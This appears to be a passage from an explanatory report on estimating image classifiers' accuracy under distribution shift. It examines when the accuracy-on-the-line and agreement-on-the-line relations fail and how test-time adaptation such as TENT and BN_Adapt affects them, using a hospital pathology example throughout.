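| Waterbirds | Telling two types of bird apart when the usual backgrounds are swapped | Inverse |
| CivilComments | Detecting toxic comments that mention various groups of people | Trade-off after full fine-tuning, very little with linear heads |
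| WildTime-Yearbook | Classifying portraits as male or female, from a different period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predicting readmission from hospital records, from a different period | Mostly positive |

They count the first four as inverse to differing extents, which is generous. The shift in Waterbirds is designed to penalise reliance on the background. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD score is accuracy on the worst-performing group, which can fall while average accuracy rises. The abstracts are the strongest of the five cases because their shift is natural.

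Teney and colleagues also list cases from other research. BERT models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, but their accuracy varied widely on HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts in that task. Another study found a subset of CIFAR images on which a classifier's accuracy falls as its ID accuracy rises. The relation can therefore fail on some test data even for CIFAR-10 and MNLI, although ALine does well on their standard shifts.

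### How a misleading feature reverses the relation

A small regression model can explain the inverse pattern. Teney and colleagues assume that the target y depends on a reliable feature, while a spurious feature is a copy of y with added noise:

y = x_rel + ε

x_spur = y + α · η

The noise level α changes between ID and OOD data. Let ε and η be independent with variance 1. A model that uses only the reliable feature has a mean squared error of 1 on both datasets. Now suppose α is 0.5 on ID data. The best ID model puts a weight of 0.2 on the reliable feature and 0.8 on the spurious one, and its error is

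0.04 + 0.64 · α²

The error of the model with the extra spurious feature is 0.2 on ID data, a fifth of the simpler model's error. If α rises to 2 on the new data, the error is 2.6, more than two and a half times the simpler model's. Teney and colleagues proved in general that an extra spurious feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error if the feature changes enough. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the spurious feature is useful on ID data.

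They did not measure agreement, so we don't know how it behaves on their datasets. A hypothetical example suggests that agreement's behaviour depends on how varied the networks are. Suppose some networks recognise birds by shape, are 90% accurate on both datasets, and make independent errors. Others use only the background, which matches the bird in 95% of ID images and 5% of OOD images.

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement |
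|---|---|---|
| Two shape networks | 82% | 82% |
| Two background networks | 100% | 100% |
| One of each | 86% | 14% |

If some networks in the collection use the background and others do not, pairs with one of each agree far less OOD than the other pairs, and R² drops. If every network uses the background, they all agree, and their agreement does not show that OOD accuracy is 5%. The most worrying case for the hospital is therefore a shortcut that all of its networks have learned.

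### Curved relations

On some shifts, the relation falls among some models and rises among others. Liang and colleagues found curved relations on their datasets that contain a spurious correlation. Teney and colleagues describe these results as having a transition point between negative and positive correlation of the accuracies on different subgroups.

The invented figures below show how this bends the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. The shortcut points to the right label on majority images and the wrong one on minority images. The ID data contain 90% majority and 10% minority images, and the OOD data contain equal numbers of both.

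| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Relies on the shortcut | 80% | 25% | 74.5% | 52.5% |
| Begins to use the real feature | 92% | 40% | 86.8% | 66.0% |
| Relies mostly on the real feature | 97% | 75% | 94.8% | 86.0% |

Learning the shortcut adds 24.5 points of ID accuracy but only 2.5 points of OOD accuracy. Later progress on the minority raises OOD accuracy more than ID accuracy, because the minority makes up half of the OOD data and only a tenth of the ID data. The probit transform doesn't straighten this curve, and a line through these four models has an R² of 0.83.

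Liang and colleagues found that agreement also followed a curve, so a user with networks of widely varying accuracy could notice the bend. If the hospital's networks are all about equally accurate, they cover only a short stretch of the curve, and a short stretch of almost any curve looks straight. Adding some weaker networks is an easy precaution.

### Noisy training labels

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, tested this first on handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits below five from the rest. They made each digit's colour a partial clue to its label, gave some of the training digits a wrong label, and trained small networks until they fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy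 rose together when there was little label noise, but the correlation became negative when there was more.

They then fine-tuned more than 400 networks on a version of fMoW in which the type of building or land use was correlated with the region of the world, and tested them on the original OOD test set. The networks were ResNets and DenseNets pretrained on ImageNet, with various widths, learning rates and weight penalties. The noise rate was 0.5.

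| Training labels | Do the networks fit them all? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No, because of early stopping, stronger penalties or smaller networks | Positive but weaker |

The reversal in these experiments required both label noise and a spurious correlation. To explain it, Sanyal and colleagues analysed a linear classifier whose inputs contain a few useful features and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. A classifier can fit wrong labels by putting small weights on many nuisance features. If the shift moves those features against the weights, the small effects add up.

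Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features with equal weights of 1. The shift moves each feature by 0.2 on average in the harmful direction, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. If no input that the classifier puts in the positive class scores above 10, the theorem says that the shift changes the prediction for such an input with probability at least

1 − exp(−k · (0.2 − 10/k)² / 2)

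for k of at least 50. This is 39% for 100 nuisance features and 99.8% for 400. A larger training set can make things worse, because it contains more wrong labels to fit. In a linear simulation, more data always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when the labels were noisy.

A noise rate of 0.5 is far higher than a hospital should expect from pathologists, so the fMoW experiment shows that a reversal can happen, not that it is common. Networks that stopped short of fitting every label kept a positive relation, so a reversal is also fairly simple to avoid. Sanyal and colleagues studied accuracy, so it is unknown how agreement behaves in these experiments. Networks that fit the same wrong labels might share mistakes, or they might use different nuisance features and disagree more on new data.

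### Whether the usual benchmarks would reveal these failures

The researchers who reported the lines never claimed that every shift has one, and Baek and colleagues left curved and negative relations for later work. The relation can be defended as useful despite exceptions, because many shifts do show the line, including some natural ones.

The strength of this defence depends on which shifts the benchmarks contain. Researchers use domain generalization benchmarks to test whether special training methods make models less reliant on spurious correlations, yet ordinary training often achieves the best OOD accuracy on them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these benchmarks leave out the hardest kind of shift, in which a spurious correlation does real harm. They derive conditions that a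 shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that a strong positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy can't occur when these conditions hold. On this view, a tight accuracy line suggests that the benchmark does not test for harmful shortcuts.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that researchers applied the conditions to image datasets from two collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that many commonly used ones show the line. It also describes a network that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes doctors insert as treatment, so it could miss collapsed lungs in patients who had not yet received a tube.

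The argument doesn't show how often harmful shortcuts occur in practice. A benchmark with a line may be a poor test of robustness but still represent the shifts that users encounter. A missing line also doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, because Gaussian noise removes the line for a different reason. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests finding better tests by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between features and labels.

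Even a dataset with a clear line overall may contain subsets on which the relation fails. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD test sets for groups of related examples that break the pattern. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. A search for exceptions will turn up some by chance, but subsets this large are less likely to be due to chance. An estimate of average accuracy could still be right on such a dataset, but the hospital could not assume that it holds for every type of tumour or patient. Both papers' conclusions are about accuracy, and it is unknown how agreement behaves on these shifts and subsets.

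The eight shifts that Baek and colleagues reported in detail give only limited support to the claim about natural shifts. Of the six with a strong line, three are close reproductions of existing test sets and two are artificial corruptions. Only the sixth, fMoW, comes from a change in where or when the model is used. The other two shifts of that kind, iWildCam and Camelyon17, lacked a strong line. Three shifts are too few to estimate a rate, but one success in three is a weaker record than six in eight.

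A hospital can get more relevant evidence from its partners. Miller and colleagues think that if a linear relation holds on one shift, it probably holds on similar shifts too. The three hospitals with labelled slides could train networks on slides from two of them, treat the third as new, and compare the agreement line with the accuracy line, repeating this until each hospital has been left out once. If the lines didn't match in any of the three tests, the fourth hospital would have good reason to label some of its own slides before trusting an estimate.

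## Experiments that adapt the model to the new data

If the fourth hospital finds a low agreement R², as it might on slides like those in Camelyon17, it can use test-time adaptation, which updates parts of a trained network on unlabelled new data while the network is in use. Researchers developed the method to raise accuracy, but on many shifts it also makes scattered accuracies and agreements fall close to straight lines.

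### Two ways to adapt a network

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers. These layers subtract a mean μ from each internal feature x, divide by a standard deviation σ, and apply a learned scale γ and shift β:

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

During training, the network computes μ and σ from the current batch of images. Afterwards, it normally uses stored values from the training data. If a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old slides, and a new stain changes these to 3 and 2, normalising with the stored values gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0 and 1. The later layers then receive inputs unlike those they trained on.

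BN_Adapt recomputes these statistics on the new images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mixed the old and new means,

μ = (N · μ_old + n · μ_new) / (N + n)

and did the same for the variances. Here n is the number of new images and N sets the weight of the old statistics. On ImageNet-C, adapting to eight images at a time raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.6%, and adapting to all the images with the same corruption raised it to 50.7%. The gain vanished for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

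TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*, also recomputes the statistics. After each batch, it adjusts γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident, by reducing their entropy (the negative of one of ATC's scores). Confident predictions are more often correct. On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the statistics alone reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and TENT reduced it to 14.3%.

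But a network can also reach low entropy by confidently assigning every image to the same class. TENT can also fail on hard shifts. When Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a handwritten-digit classifier to photographs of house numbers, the classifier's error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### The lines before and after adaptation

*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* describes experiments with seven adaptation methods on nine shifts. The number of network architectures is given as more than 40 in the introduction but more than 30 in the description of the set-up. The researchers used corrupted images only at the highest severity.

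The network adapted to each batch of new images, then classified that batch and a batch of ID images. Both accuracies were therefore measured on the adapted network. Because the network kept changing, each accuracy is an average over many successive versions of it.

On Camelyon17, adapting the networks with TENT raised the agreement R² from 0.15 to 0.97 and the accuracy R² from 0.33 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise, both R² values were below 0.4 before adaptation and close to 1 afterwards. The networks tested on Camelyon17 included some with random internal features and a trained last layer. Including such weak networks makes a high R² easier to reach, but it can't explain the increase if the same networks were used before and after adaptation.

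The accuracy estimates also improved. On Gaussian noise, TENT reduced their mean absolute error (MAE) from 11.99 to 2.34 percentage points, although the paper elsewhere gives the first figure as 10.76. The table shows results for whole datasets, averaged over all corruptions where a dataset has several. Its last four columns give the MAE in percentage points.

| New data | Error rate before | Error rate with TENT | ALine-D before | ALine-D with TENT | ATC before | ATC with TENT |
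|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 31.4% | 15.4% | 5.87 | 0.77 | 8.31 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 59.0% | 41.1% | 7.22 | 0.88 | 5.05 | 6.60 |
| ImageNet-C | 80.4% | 56.6% | 5.95 | 4.57 | 3.95 | 5.98 |
| Camelyon17 | 34.1% | 14.4% | 13.46 | 2.27 | 14.91 | 3.00 |
| iWildCam | 50.3% | 47.4% | 2.82 | 2.96 | 7.12 | 5.44 |

TENT cut ALine-D's error in estimating accuracy by more than four fifths on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Camelyon17. The Camelyon17 result is the most relevant to the fourth hospital, because TENT also more than halved the networks' error rate there.

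The improvement was modest on ImageNet-C and absent on iWildCam, although TENT made the linear fits tighter on iWildCam too. BN_Adapt did not help ALine-D on ImageNet-C either. After adaptation, ALine-D's error was 6.09 points, compared with 2.63 for DOC-Feat.

### Why the lines might tighten

The researchers' explanation uses the Gaussian theorem, in which accuracies follow a line exactly if the shift changes only the scale of the class means and covariances. They tested this condition on CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise, using the features that enter each network's last layer. For each class, they computed the cosine similarity between the ID and OOD means, and did the same for the covariances. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

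They also tested networks without normalization layers and networks with layer normalization, which uses each image's own features and so has no stored statistics to replace.

| Networks | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances | Accuracy R² | Agreement R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, stored statistics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| No normalization | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
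| Layer normalization | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Batch normalization with BN_Adapt | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper's introduction swaps the accuracy and agreement figures in the table's first row. All four measures increase down the table, as the explanation predicts. After BN_Adapt, the means and covariances have nearly the same directions on the old and new data, so the shift is almost entirely a change of scale.

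The theorem also predicts that the slope of the accuracy line is α/γ, where α and γ are the factors by which the shift scales the class means and the standard deviations. Averaged over architectures, the predicted slope was 0.751 and the measured slope was 0.758 with BN_Adapt, compared with 0.753 and 0.778 with TENT. The match was looser for checkpoints from different stages of training, with a predicted slope of 0.782 and a measured slope of 0.838.

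After adaptation on ImageNet-C shot noise, ID and OOD accuracy still followed a tight line, even though a gap of about 40 points remained between them. The line therefore doesn't arise simply because adaptation closes the gap.

One reason to treat the explanation as partial is that the theorem covers classifiers that share one set of features, whereas each network here has its own features and so its own α/γ. With BN_Adapt, the predicted slopes had a standard deviation of 0.075 across architectures. At 95% ID accuracy, slopes one standard deviation below and above the average give OOD accuracies of 87% and 91%. That range is wide for networks that follow one line with an R² of 0.99, though errors in measuring the scales may account for some of it.

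It is also unclear why adaptation aligns the features so well. New normalisation statistics would not have helped in the earlier simulation, where noise harmed one linear classifier far more than another. Each classifier's inputs all had the same variance, so dividing them by a larger standard deviation would shrink its score without changing the sign, and both accuracies would stay the same. Normalising features in many layers of a deep network must matter in some way that the researchers did not identify.

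The theorem concerns accuracy, and the researchers offer no theory for agreement. In the Gaussian setting, agreement falls on the same line as accuracy only when the classifiers' errors are correlated to the right degree. The experiments did not measure whether adaptation produces that correlation.

### Networks without batch normalization

The effect is strongest for methods that update batch-normalization layers or the features as a whole. T3A, which adapts only the last layer, gave an R² of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement on Gaussian noise. SAR, a method for vision transformers, tightened the lines less consistently than the batch-normalization methods. The hospital may therefore see a less consistent effect if it uses a foundation model, since many of these are transformers with layer normalization.

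Agreement can also be misleading for layer normalization without adaptation, where the agreement R² in the table is fairly high, at 0.86, but the accuracy R² is only 0.56. A cut-off of 0.95 would reject this line, but a user with a lower cut-off might trust it.

### Which network the estimate describes

After adaptation, ALine estimates the accuracy of the adapted network, not the original one, so the hospital can rely on the estimate only if it uses the adapted network on its slides.

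On CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2, fMoW and ImageNet-R (artistic renderings of ImageNet classes), the networks followed tight lines both before and after adaptation, even though adaptation did not improve their OOD accuracy and sometimes lowered it. In such cases, the hospital can estimate accuracy before and after adaptation and keep whichever version of the model has the higher estimate. *Reliable Test-Time Adaptation via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, 2023), an earlier workshop version of this research, proposed using the estimates to tell when adaptation helps and when it hurts.

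On a shift like Camelyon17, estimated accuracy can't be compared before and after adaptation, because the original networks don't follow a linear trend and their accuracy estimates are unreliable. A hospital may learn that its adapted network is about 85% accurate without learning whether adaptation improved it.

Adaptation can do harm when tumours are more or less common in the new data than in training. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) analyses a classifier with one feature, whose threshold moves to the mean of the new data. Suppose healthy patches average −1 on this feature and tumour patches average +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two were equally common in training, the original threshold is 0.

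If only 10% of the new patches contain tumour and nothing else has changed, the original threshold is 84% accurate. Adaptation moves the threshold to the mean of the new data, −0.8, and accuracy falls to 62%. This happens because the method corrects for a change in appearance when only the class proportions have changed. Real networks are more complex, but BN_Adapt also subtracts the mean of the new data. Half of the patches in Camelyon17 contain tumour, so results on this dataset don't show how well adaptation works where tumours are rare.

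A network that keeps adapting can also deteriorate after the hospital has estimated its accuracy. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, warn that adapted networks can collapse to near-zero accuracy without any visible sign. They propose an alarm that tracks the network's uncertainty and limits the probability of a false alarm. That limit depends on whether uncertainty still separates right from wrong predictions well enough, which the hospital can't check without labels.

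### Choosing adaptation settings without labels

Adaptation methods have settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of update steps per batch, and poor choices can ruin a network. Networks adapted by the same method with different settings mostly fell on one line, so the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest ID accuracy after adaptation. For TENT, they varied one setting at a time, and the table shows how many percentage points the chosen network's OOD accuracy was below the best candidate's.

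| What varied | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 9.70 | 2.80 | 1.14 |
| Batch size | 0.77 | 5.61 | 1.74 | 1.37 |
| Update steps | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most gaps are below two points. The largest, 9.70 points, arose because networks with very low learning rates deviated from the line on ImageNet-C. They probably deviated because TENT barely changes γ and β at such rates, which makes it nearly the same as BN_Adapt, and different adaptation methods follow different lines.

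The best competing selection score, IM, had a smaller average gap on ImageNet-C (1.05 points against 4.0), but its average gap on Camelyon17 was 23.5 points. Choosing the network with the lowest entropy gave an even larger gap on Camelyon17, 32.3 points, which is unsurprising because TENT already minimises entropy.

The researchers also compared five adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, using a separate agreement line for each. The methods ranked in the same order by estimated accuracy as by true accuracy.

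In an independent test on five datasets, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024, *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*) got more mixed results from choosing settings by ID accuracy. This method reliably screened out collapsed networks but usually missed the best settings. For EATA, a method related to TENT, the chosen settings fell short of the best by between 0.21 points on ImageNetV2 and 7.11 on ImageNet-C. For AdaContrast, which adapts all of a network's weights, they were almost as good as the best on every dataset. The group measured ID accuracy only after adaptation had finished, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier results.

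A method that doesn't suit the shift can lower accuracy even with the best settings. On DomainNet-126, a collection of images in different styles, the best settings for TENT gave 52.2% accuracy, while the unadapted network scored 54.7%. Cygert and colleagues also found that choosing settings with just 100 labelled test images usually came within one point of the best result. A hospital that can get 100 patches labelled could use them to avoid poor settings.

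### Later work

A search of arXiv papers from 2025 and 2026 found no independent attempt, successful or failed, to replicate the tightened agreement lines. Cygert and colleagues tested selection by in-distribution accuracy but did not fit an agreement line.

ALine also needs labelled ID data and several adapted networks, whereas TENT needs only one network and the new images. *AETTA* (2024) proposes an accuracy estimator for cases where the original data are unavailable. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), this estimator uses disagreement between predictions that one network makes with random parts switched off.

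Jhawar and Wang found that presenting the same images in a different order could change which adaptation method was best on CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126. They prove that no selector can reliably choose the best method in such cases if it uses only summaries that ignore the order. ALine avoids this limit because the user runs each method before comparing them, but its estimates apply to the order in which the images arrived. A hospital that processes one slide at a time should therefore adapt and test its networks on patches in that order, not shuffled.
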